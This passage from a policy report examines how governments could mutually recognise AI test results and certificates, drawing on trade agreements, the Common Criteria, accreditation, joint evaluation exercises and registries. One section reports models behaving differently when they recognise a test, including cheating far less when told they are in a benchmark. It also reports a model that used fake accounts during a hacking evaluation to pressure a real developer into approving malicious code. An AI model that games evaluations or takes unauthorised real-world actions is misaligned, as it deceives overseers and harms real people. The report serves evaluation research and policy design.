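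The two systems also gave exporters unequal reasons to want recognition. The EU let manufacturers declare for themselves that such products were safe, so American exporters had little need for a certificate that Europe would recognise. European exporters did need one for the American market. The European Commission later asked the United States to accept manufacturers' declarations too, and OSHA invited public comments on the idea in October 2008. OSHA refused two years later. Safety and Health Magazine's *OSHA decides against using EU’s electrical safety system* reports that the agency's head, David Michaels, defended the existing system as reliable and cost-effective.

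AI hiring tools create the same mismatch, because the EU lets providers assess their own tools while New York City requires an independent audit. A government that requires outside checks benefits foreign firms by recognising their certificates, but its own firms gain little in return if the partner requires none. The obvious next step is for the partner to ask that government to drop its outside checks.

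The medicines annex covered factory inspections, and the two sides never fully implemented it in almost two decades. In March 2017 the Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017* replaced it with a new version. Under the new version, published by the US Trade Representative as *Amended Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices*, the EU assesses whether American inspections are equivalent to its own, while the United States assesses whether European authorities are capable of carrying out inspections.

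The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then approved the authorities of EU member states in groups, starting with seven of today's members in November 2017 and ending with Slovakia in July 2019. From then on, European importers no longer had to retest human medicines made and tested in the United States if each batch came with a manufacturer's certificate. The same process for veterinary medicines took from May 2023 to May 2026. Both sides have kept the right to inspect factories in the other's territory, and the working arrangement still does not cover human vaccines.

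An AI coalition could do the same. If Britain's evaluators were ready before Japan's, the other members could accept British reports straight away and Japanese reports once Japan's evaluators met the same standard.

The medical devices annex was the most controversial. According to the FDA (1998), it covered inspection reports on manufacturers' quality systems and some product evaluations. Clinica's *EU/US devices trade agreement not yet awhile* reports that the annex fell behind schedule because the two sides had not finished formally listing assessment bodies. Consumer groups opposed the annex in principle. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from an alliance of American and European groups, objected that the annex handed public duties to private bodies in another country. The paper also warned that such agreements make the two sides' rules harder to improve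 by tying them together.

Article 15 of the agreement partly addresses the warning by letting each side choose its own level of protection. But a government that adds a new check must also recognise foreign bodies to carry it out, or the other side may suspend the annex. This gives officials a reason to hesitate before adding checks. AI regulators will have to change their tests often, so an agreement on AI should let new safety checks take effect immediately and give the other side a fixed period to propose its own assessors.

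TACD also argued that recognition should never extend to decisions to approve a product. That is a good rule for frontier models. British officials can use a Canadian laboratory's findings about a model's ability to assist cyberattacks and still decide for themselves whether the model's safeguards are good enough for it to be released.

Negotiators seem to have learned from the difficult sectors. The later *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the United States and Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway covers only telecoms, electromagnetic compatibility and recreational craft.

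Marine equipment is an exception to the rule that such agreements leave the importer's requirements in place. *The US / EC Mutual Recognition Agreement on Marine Equipment*, a US Coast Guard page, describes the goal as letting a manufacturer reach several markets by meeting one set of requirements. The treaty, the *Agreement between the European Community and the United States of America* (2004), has an article on the equivalence of technical regulations. The two sides could treat their regulations as equivalent because both had already based them on the rules of the International Maritime Organization.

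### The Common Criteria arrangement for IT security

The closest precedent for AI is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A laboratory examines the product, and a national certification body oversees the work and issues the certificate. Evaluations have seven levels of assurance, from level 1, where the laboratory mainly checks that the security functions work as described, to level 7, which requires a mathematical treatment of the design.

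About thirty countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Some members issue certificates, while others only accept them. A country that cannot afford its own laboratories can still use the results, and an issuing country can stop issuing certificates but keep accepting them, as Britain did in 2019. Before a country may issue certificates, experts from issuing members watch its certification body handle real evaluations. Other members re-examine each issuing body at least every five years.

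Until 2014, members accepted one another's certificates up to level 4. Critics, especially in the American government, complained that evaluations at the higher levels were slow and expensive, and that results depended too much on which laboratory did the work. Under the revised arrangement, members generally have to accept certificates only up to level 2. The limit rises to level 4 when the evaluation follows a collaborative protection profile, a document in which governments, laboratories and manufacturers agree on the requirements and tests for one type of product. If a firewall has a level 4 certificate that is not based on such a profile, other members need to recognise only the part of the evaluation that corresponds to level 2.

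Members may also refuse a certificate when accepting it would conflict with their own laws, such as those protecting classified information. A smaller European group continued to recognise certificates at much higher levels for smart cards and similar hardware. Its experts shared attack methods in confidence and agreed on how to rate them, which would have been difficult among thirty governments. The EU has since replaced that group's arrangement with its own certification scheme.

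For AI, this suggests that countries can widely recognise a test that spells out every step, such as one that measures selection rates in a hiring tool. Assessing whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon is more like a high-level security evaluation. The result depends heavily on the testers' skill and how much access the developer gives them, and a government may not want to share the most dangerous findings. Recognition of these assessments will probably start among a few governments whose evaluators already work together.

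Repeated testing is also more valuable when the stakes are high. Suppose a laboratory has a 70 per cent chance of finding a dangerous flaw. If two such laboratories test independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 91 per cent (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). If the second country accepts the first laboratory's report instead, the chance stays at 70 per cent. The gain is smaller if both laboratories use the same methods, and it disappears if they always miss the same flaws. But frontier developers can afford a second evaluation, so governments should be more reluctant to waive it than to waive a second bias test on a small firm's hiring tool.

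The Common Criteria also show how recognition can expand through profiles. If evaluators agreed on a detailed way to test one dangerous capability, members could accept one another's results for that capability and keep testing the others themselves.

### Relying on accreditation

Countries can make foreign certificates easier to trust without listing every laboratory in a treaty. If the Toronto company has an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an accreditation body has assessed the certifier against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another against a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17011.

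ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have relevant knowledge of AI available for the audit. The standard matters most where general auditing experience is not enough. An experienced auditor of factory quality systems can tell whether a firm keeps its records in order, but may not notice that its bias tests use unsuitable data. The standard came out in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, so the earliest certificates were issued before there was a finished international text on how to audit AI management.

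Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced two organisations in January 2026: ILAC, for laboratories and inspection bodies, and IAF, for certifiers. Older treaties and laws still name ILAC and IAF. The trade agreement between Australia and the EU avoids the problem of outdated names. Under its *Annex 8-A Conformity Assessment*, published by the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), reports from bodies in the EU qualify if their accreditation body belongs to the ILAC or IAF arrangements "or their successors".

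That annex shows how a treaty can oblige a government to accept private accreditation. Australia accepts the reports of any body with the right accreditation, so the two governments need not negotiate over individual laboratories. Australia may still require final approval or registration for electrical safety, the sector that also caused trouble between the EU and the United States.

Without such a treaty, accreditation has less legal force. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from CEN and CENELEC, describes the agreements between accreditation bodies as binding under international law. This is misleading outside the EU, because regulators are not parties to those agreements. In the EU, a separate law requires national authorities to accept accreditations from other member states if the accreditation bodies have passed peer evaluation.

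The report also identifies ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, as the preferred basis for outside checks of high-risk AI. A certifier accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 audits would therefore need separate accreditation to certify the hiring tool itself. A coalition that relies on accreditation should name the exact activity it will accept, because a buyer may otherwise mistake an accredited audit of the firm for an accredited test of its software.

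### What the AI Act leaves to recognise

The European Commission's *Article 39* allows assessment bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU to do the work of notified bodies. They must meet the same requirements as European notified bodies, including independence and competence, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The Montreal laboratory could therefore certify face-recognition systems for the European market only after Canada and the EU had reached an agreement covering this work.

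How much an agreement would achieve depends on Article 43, which sets out who needs a notified body. For most high-risk systems that are not part of already regulated products, such as tools for hiring, education and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems, so there is no outside certificate to recognise. Providers of biometric systems can choose between self-assessment and a notified body if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, that cover the requirements. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body.

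By October 2026 the EU had cited only the standard on quality management. If the other standards are still missing when the requirements take effect in December 2027, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need an outside certificate, and demand for certificates from foreign laboratories will rise. Once the standards are in place, many providers will probably choose to assess themselves, and that demand will fall.

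There is more scope for recognition when AI is part of a product that already needs outside certification. The OECD lists lifts, toys and medical devices among the many sectors covered by the EU's agreement with Switzerland, although part of the agreement later lapsed in a political dispute. Suppose a Swiss lift uses AI to detect whether someone is standing in the doorway. A Swiss body authorised to certify lifts for the EU could not simply add the AI requirements to its checks, because the agreement works through lists of laws and assessment bodies. The two sides would probably have to add the AI Act to the annex and confirm that the body was competent in AI.

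As of early December 2026, no published mutual recognition agreement specifically covers AI assessments, and no government appears to have announced negotiations on one. Under Recital 127 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission should pursue such agreements, but it has no deadline. In 2023, the Commission listed seven partners for its existing agreements on goods: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. Canada and Japan could therefore try to add an AI annex to their existing agreements, but Britain was not on the list and would have to negotiate a new agreement.

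None of this would help much with frontier models. Notified bodies certify high-risk systems, while the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, so Article 39 gives a foreign evaluator of such models no special status. But the AI Office could publish the conditions under which it will consider outside evaluators' reports, wherever the evaluators are based, and Britain, Canada and Japan could publish the same ones. This would be weaker than a treaty, because each authority could change its policy, but it could begin within months.

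New York City's audit rule also allows foreign auditors without a treaty. It requires auditors to be independent of the employer and the maker of the tool, but not to be American. The Toronto company's customers could use an auditor from Paris today, and the same auditor could help the company prepare its European file, as long as this did not compromise the auditor's independence.

### One-way equivalence in California

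A government can also accept another's rule without asking for anything in return. California's SB 53 allows this for incident reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is meant to deal with catastrophic risk and its reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. Once a developer declares to the office that it wants to use the federal rule, it counts as complying with California's reporting requirements as long as it meets the federal ones.

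California keeps two safeguards. A developer that chooses the federal rule and breaks it also violates California law, so the state can still enforce the duty. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

But the federal rule need not require developers to send their reports to California. So if the state accepts a federal rule, even a strict one, it could learn about a dangerous incident later than it does now, or not at all. Before designating a rule, the office should arrange for the federal government to forward the reports.

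One-way acceptance would also work between countries. Canada could decide that a developer which reports an incident under the EU's code has met a Canadian reporting duty, as long as Canadian officials receive a copy. Canada could do this without a treaty and reverse it if the code became weaker. But it would have no right to advance notice of changes, and its own developers would gain no easier access to Europe. One-way acceptance is therefore best for reports and documents that a government is content to receive in another country's format. A government that wants foreign markets to accept its own laboratories has to negotiate.

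### How many countries are prepared

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference in November 2026, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Thirteen of the countries are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income and three are poorer. One indicator combines mutual recognition of certification with dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries, so at most seven, had what the study calls "relatively stable arrangements" on this indicator.

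The result says less about recognition than the indicator's name suggests. The study asks six yes-or-no questions for this indicator:

- whether the national accreditation body has signed an IAF or ILAC arrangement
- whether the country has agreed with another to cooperate on regulating AI
- whether it has a way to handle cross-border complaints about AI
- whether it has taken part in joint investigations or similar cooperation since 2024
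- whether its courts or authorities have ruled on foreign AI providers since 2024
- whether it has compliance reviews or market-access rules for AI services from abroad

The answers place each country in one of five tiers, and the top two count as relatively stable. Only the highest tier requires the accreditation body to have signed a recognition arrangement. A country that accepts no foreign certificates can still reach the second tier if it investigates and rules on foreign AI firms and has either a complaints procedure or market-access rules. A country with none of the last four items on the list falls into the bottom tier, even if its accreditation body has signed every recognition arrangement.

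The study charts each country's results by indicator but gives no overall scores or rankings. A coalition using the chart to choose partners would still have to check separately whether a country accepts foreign certificates. The other indicators give more information about the groundwork for recognition. About two-thirds of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and more than 40 per cent had them for independent verification and continuing compliance reviews. These figures cover arrangements that exist on paper or have produced some public record, but do not show whether a regulator elsewhere would trust the results.

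The study recommends that countries start with joint evaluations and exchanges about methods, and only gradually explore mutual recognition of results. Experience with medicines supports that order, since the revised annex built on years of pilot projects in which European and American inspectors worked together.

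## Making test results comparable between countries

A government that accepts a foreign test report gives up running the test itself, so it needs good reason to think its own testers would have reached much the same result. That is easy to believe for the telecoms equipment that many existing agreements cover. But two institutes can get different scores for the same AI model because one of them cut off the model's answers too early.

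Laboratories distinguish repeatability, where one team gets the same result again with the same equipment, from reproducibility, where another team gets it with its own equipment. Recognition depends on reproducibility. Two teams can make the same mistake, but other countries have little reason to rely on a result that a second competent team cannot reproduce.

Most of the evidence on whether governments can reproduce each other's AI tests comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are government institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it a year later. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which coordinated the network in 2026, reports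 in its post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that members agree others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation.

### What evaluators must fix or report

The network completed its first guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests scored by software, often with another AI model as the judge. The table draws mainly on its advice.

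| What to fix or report | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Model version and provider | Some hosts run compressed copies of a model that perform worse |
| Prompts | Clearer instructions or worked examples can raise the score |
| Tools and environment | A model with internet access may look up the answers |
| Number of attempts | More attempts give more chances to succeed |
| Scoring | Judges may disagree about what counts as a pass |
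| Sampling settings, such as temperature | A higher temperature makes answers more random |
| Safeguards on or off | With safeguards on, a model may refuse a task that it could do |

The number of attempts a model is allowed can greatly affect its test results. A model that has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.9^10), so one institute could truthfully report 10 per cent and another 65 per cent for the same model.

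NAAIMES advises evaluators to always score answers in the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompts depends on the test's purpose. Two institutes testing the Toronto company's hiring tool for bias should use identical inputs and settings, because they want to know how the tool treats applicants in normal use. If they want to know the most a frontier model could do for a criminal, each institute should look for the prompts that work best and report how much effort it put into finding them.

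A model's answers can vary between runs with identical settings, even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how the provider groups requests on its servers.

The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents (systems that use tools and work through many steps on their own), safeguards, or how a model tends to behave. Those tests address much of what regulators most want to know about frontier models. The network plans to work on agents next. The common evaluation framework that the Paris Declaration's signatories promised would need rules at least as specific as those in the guidance.

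### The network's joint tests

The institutes have published three joint exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined each member's part in them. They had found no later joint exercise by November 2026.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Language exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | US, UK and Singapore, with input from others | Nine members, without the US | Nine members, without the US |
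| Who ran the models | All three | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated one language each | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking tasks |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking, all unnamed |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, multilingual questions | Harmful requests in five categories, including privacy and violent crime | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking challenges |
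| Languages | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |

The pilot is the best evidence on reproducibility because three institutes tested the same model separately. Their scores on the mathematics test at first differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes shared their code and transcripts, and traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the software that extracted its final answer. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, compared with 96.4 for the United States and 94.8 for the United Kingdom (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

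On the reading test, the model scored 73.3 out of 100 at the British institute, 77.5 at Singapore's and 82.7 at the American institute, and nobody could fix the difference as an error. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving the prompt. If a regulator had set a limit of 80, the model would have exceeded it only in the American test. The British score fairly measured the model's performance with basic instructions, but it was a poor guide to what the model could do for a determined user.

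Singapore ran the language exercise in all ten languages, and institutes with native speakers then checked an AI judge's verdicts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. For example, a user asked whether a lock of a named person's hair would do for a DNA test. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the user.

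Some disagreements came from differences in national law. One request was meant to test whether the models would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had already expired in Canada, so helping would have been harmless there. Two countries could therefore run this test correctly and still need to score the same response differently.

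AI judges did worse at grading agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the agent exercise, one judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but stricter in Mandarin. An institute that relied on such a judge would therefore get both the overall level and the comparison between languages wrong.

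A good safety score can also come from a lack of ability. One model appeared to protect sensitive information better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers suspected that it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

In tests of two models on two public sets of hacking challenges, one model's average score on the easier set fell by about 39 per cent as the temperature setting rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while the other's barely changed. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process made almost no difference. Faults in the test itself mattered more. The instructions for one task named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. On the easier set, 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's showed signs of technical faults. Some of those tasks were still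 solvable, but a regulator who saw only the scores might have thought the models less capable than they were.

These exercises provide more information about how to test than about whether each member can run the tests. In the two later exercises, the lead institutes ran most of the models, and many of the others translated tasks and reviewed answers. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise, though they could not tell whether this was by choice. Canada belongs to the founding group proposed earlier, with the EU, Britain and Japan. The other three have each run a model in at least one exercise, so a sensible first step would be for Canada to repeat one of their tests on its own equipment.

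### When chance decides the verdict

Two institutes can use exactly the same method and still disagree because they happened to draw different tasks. Suppose each draws 200 hacking tasks independently from the same large pool. The model solves 40 per cent of one institute's tasks and 48 per cent of the other's. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is:

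√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

The gap of 8 points is about 1.6 standard errors. Two identical tests would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in ten, so the gap is weak evidence that the institutes did anything differently. But if a model can be released only if it solves at most 45 per cent of the tasks, this model passes at one institute and fails at the other.

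Larger samples help, but not much when the model is close to the limit. The table shows how often two identical tests would produce opposite results, depending on the share of the whole pool that the model can solve.

| Tasks per institute | Margin of error (95% confidence) | Opposite verdicts if the true rate is 40% | Opposite verdicts if it is 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±7 points | 12% | 46% |
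| 1,000 | ±3 points | 0.1% | 38% |
| 10,000 | ±1 point | almost never | 4% |

With 1,000 tasks each, the institutes would almost always agree about a model that solves 40 per cent of the pool, but still often disagree about one that solves 44 per cent. A larger sample also makes real differences in method easier to see. If the gap were still 8 points, it would be about 3.6 standard errors, and the institutes should compare their code as they did in the pilot.

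For results close to the limit, agreeing on a margin is cheaper than running thousands more tasks. With 200 tasks and a margin of 7 points either side of the 45 per cent limit, a model would pass below 38 per cent, fail above 52 and need more testing in between. The results of 40 and 48 per cent would then lead to the same decision in both countries. With 1,000 tasks, the uncertain range would shrink to between 42 and 48 per cent. Governments would also have to agree on what happens while the extra testing is done. If the tests measure a dangerous ability, the cautious choice is to delay release or keep the safeguards on.

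Running 1,000 different tasks is better than running the same 200 tasks five times, because repeated runs show only how much the model varies on those tasks. In the agent exercise, uncertainty fell over about the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off.

NAAIMES suggests a rule of thumb that makes the samples even smaller. Evaluators should keep 20 to 30 per cent of their tasks for the final score and use most of the rest to improve their prompts, since a prompt tuned on the final tasks may score too well. A set of 200 tasks would leave 40 to 60 for the final score. With 50 tasks, the margin of error is about 14 points, so a score of 45 per cent could reflect a true rate anywhere from 31 to 59 per cent. The network adds that the number of tasks matters more than the percentages, and that the final set should take priority when a test has legal consequences.

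### What other laboratories do

Chemists check their methods on reference materials, samples in which the amount of a substance is already known. If a water laboratory measures a sample that contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and gets 14, it has a problem with its equipment or its method.

In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories without telling them the answer. It scores each laboratory by dividing the laboratory's error by a standard deviation set for the test. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction calls for action. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, requires them to compare their results with those of other laboratories where possible and appropriate. An importing country can therefore check a foreign laboratory's record before accepting its report.

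The network's pilot was close to a proficiency test. If an organiser had set the correct result for the mathematics test at 96 per cent, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, Singapore's first result would have scored −6.1, its corrected result 0.2 and the British result −1.2. Singapore would have learned from the first score that something was wrong, without anyone reading its code.

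An AI scheme would need a reference model that stays the same, which rules out commercial models that their developers update without notice. A model with open weights is suitable because every institute can run an identical copy and check that the file matches. The scheme would also need tasks that the institutes have not seen, an organiser with no stake in the results, and someone to check that every task can be solved. For safety testing, the organiser could train a hidden flaw into a model, much as chemists add a known amount of a pollutant to a sample, and see which institutes find it.

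The main weakness is that reference models become outdated quickly. An institute may get the right score for an old open model and still fail to bring out the full abilities of a new agent that works for hours with dozens of tools. The organiser would have to replace the model often, perhaps every year, and separately test how well institutes evaluate agents. Even then, a good record would show only that an institute can carry out the agreed test, not that the test predicts real harm.

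### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a water sample tested for lead, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In the 2025 agent exercise, reviewers of the English tasks noticed only a few cases in which a model seemed aware that it was in a simulation. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests indicate a weakening in newer models of several properties that make monitoring possible.

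Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes what the model does. In its own audits, Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

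A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its results a lot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task that tempted it to do so. The rate fell to 7 per cent when a sentence was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment was a few days' work on one artificial task, so the numbers may not hold elsewhere.

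If Britain's instructions included such a sentence and Canada's did not, the two countries could report 7 and 34 per cent for the same model. A common protocol would remove this disagreement but could make matters worse, because both countries might then report 7 per cent for a model that cheats far more often in ordinary use. A better protocol would require each institute to run the same tasks with and without hints that the model is being tested, and to report both results. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report when a model says it suspects a test, but warns that a model may suspect one without saying so.

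Evaluators can also make tests more realistic, but this carries risks. In 2026 UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work. The new conditions are safer, but a partner should not compare results from before and after the change as if they came from the same test.

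Researchers at AISI later repeated the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. Institutes could immediately adopt this as a common scoring rule.

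Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than failure. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. A country that accepts a foreign report should therefore give more weight to the failures it records than to a clean result.

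### Tasks that lose value when shared

Two institutes can compare results most easily by using the same tasks. But once tasks circulate, they may end up in a model's training data, and its score then partly reflects memorization. Tasks about biological weapons or hacking can also help the people the tests are meant to guard against.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute argues for disclosing a test's purpose and method while withholding sensitive tasks. NIST, the American standards institute, also relies on secrecy, since its new evaluation platform grades models on data that only NIST holds, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

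Common protocols help more with secrecy than with test awareness, because countries can share a method without sharing every task. Two institutes could write separate task sets to the same specification, with the same mix of subjects and scoring rules. To check that the sets are equally hard, each institute would run the same reference model on its own equipment. If that model solved 50 per cent of the British tasks and 42 per cent of the Canadian ones, and the samples were large enough to rule out chance, the Canadian set would be harder for that model. The institutes could then replace some tasks before testing new models. However, a set that is harder for the reference model may not be harder for a new one.

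With separate sets, results can again differ by chance because each institute has its own sample of tasks. Separate sets also make it harder for an outsider to spot a bad task, such as the one with the missing file. Institutes could let a few cleared experts from partner countries inspect the secret tasks, and publish the tasks once they are too old to be useful or dangerous. An institute could also publish a digital fingerprint of the tasks before the test, so that others could later check that nobody had changed them.

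When an institute tests a commercial model over the internet, its secret test tasks pass through the company's servers, and the company could keep them and train on them. The institute therefore needs either a copy of the model to run on its own machines or a contract that forbids the company from storing the prompts. Countries that share secret tasks should all insist on the same terms, because a leak through one institute would spoil the test for the rest.

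## Building a shared registry

Officials in another country can use a test report only if they can find it, see which version of the system it describes and check that nobody has withdrawn it. A registry, a maintained list with an identifier and a status for each entry, lets them do this. The word "registry" covers four kinds of list.

| What it lists | Question it answers | Decision it supports |
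|---|---|---|
| Standards | Which methods exist, and which edition is current? | Which standard to adopt or map |
| Assessment bodies and certificates | Is this laboratory competent, and is its certificate valid? | Whether to accept a certificate |
| AI systems or models | Who is responsible for this system, and where is it on sale? | Whom to investigate, and where to order a recall |
| Test results | How did this version do, and in which test? | Whether to skip a repeat test |

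The registry's records work best as separate, linked lists, because a different organisation holds the facts for each. For example, an accreditation body knows when it suspends a laboratory, but only the developer knows when it has retrained its model. A Canadian official who looks up a hiring tool could follow the links to its bias test, the laboratory that ran it and the standard the laboratory followed.

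### Existing and planned registries

| Registry | Legal basis | Main fields | Size | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Standards Exchange Database | None; the UN agency ITU runs it with ISO and IEC | Title, publisher, subject | More than 700 documents at its launch in July 2025 | Public |
| NANDO, for notified bodies | EU product laws, including the AI Act | Name, number, what the body may assess | Well over a thousand bodies, for all products | Public |
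| IAF CertSearch, for management system certificates | Rules between accreditors and certifiers | Firm, standard, scope, certifier, status | Hundreds of thousands of certificates | Public look-up |
| China's algorithm and generative AI filings | Regulations in force since 2022 and 2023 | Provider, field of use, self-assessment | 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, and more since | Names and filing numbers only |
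| EU database for high-risk systems | AI Act, Articles 49 and 71 | Provider, system, purpose, status | Not yet built | Mostly public |

A ministry can check the standards database to see whether a standard exists, but not whether any regulator accepts it. A coalition could add that information cheaply by having each member mark the standards it recognises.

NANDO is more directly useful for recognition because each entry lists what a body may assess. In the July 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council added codes for AI, including codes for remote biometric identification, systems that process images and video, and emerging technologies such as agents. The Montreal laboratory that wants to certify face-recognition systems would probably need the first two. But NANDO will be incomplete for a while, because bodies that already inspect products such as lifts may assess the AI in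 those products before being designated under the AI Act, if authorities have already checked the bodies' independence and competence. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation.

Certifiers supply the records in IAF CertSearch, so a firm cannot list itself as certified. A buyer can also check which part of a firm an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers.

China has required providers to register some algorithms since 2022. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Model Registries* that the rule covers algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and that providers must file within ten days of launch. For public chatbots, the 2023 rules added a security assessment, and in practice providers wait for the authorities to clear a service before launching it. Registration is mainly meant to control AI's effect on public opinion, so a foreign regulator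 learns little about safety from a Chinese filing number.

### The EU database for high-risk systems

The Toronto company will have to register its hiring tool in the EU database before selling it in Paris. Standard Intelligence's *Regulator interaction*, a compliance guide, lists fields such as the provider's contact details and the system's name, tracing reference, purpose and status. The Act also requires the countries of sale, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. It does not require a separate entry for test results, but the instructions must state how accurate the system is.

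Most entries will be public, but the public will be unable to look up some of the systems with the most power over people's lives. The European Commission's *Article 71* page mentions exceptions for tests in real-world conditions and for certain systems. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control belong in a secure section that only the Commission and market surveillance authorities can read, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead, as Secure Privacy (2026) notes.

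Legislators argued most about tools that are used in a high-risk field but are exempt from the main requirements because they perform only a minor task, such as reformatting CVs. Providers decide for themselves whether a tool qualifies. The Commission proposed removing the duty to register these tools. Industry welcomed the proposal, but civil society groups and some legislators warned of an enforcement loophole (IAPP's *A view from Brussels*). Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* reports that the final deal kept the duty but reduced the information required.

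The law removed two fields from these entries: the provider's summary of why the tool is not high-risk, and the list of countries where it is available. An entry will still name the legal ground for the exemption, and authorities can request the full assessment. But a group that represents job seekers won't be able to read the provider's reasons, so it will struggle to spot a false claim.

The database is also late. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reports that the Commission now expects to set it up in the second half of 2027. The amendments postponed the main requirements but not the separate article on registration, so read literally, the duty to register began on 2 August 2026, before the database existed. It makes more sense to read the duty as postponed too, because the rules that classify a hiring tool as high-risk do not apply until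 December 2027. The EU's database for medical devices, EUDAMED, was also delayed. The EU planned to have it ready in 2020, but firms did not have to use the first parts of it until May 2026.

Systems already on sale when the high-risk rules start to apply fall outside them unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A member of the European Parliament quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* warned that this gives companies a reason to release their riskiest systems early. Someone who searches the database for a hiring tool and finds nothing will not know whether the provider broke the law or started selling before December 2027. Letting providers of older systems register them voluntarily and say why they are exempt could reduce this confusion.

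### Proposals for registering frontier models

The EU database does not cover frontier models. Their developers must instead notify the Commission when a model reaches 10^25 operations in training, and the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

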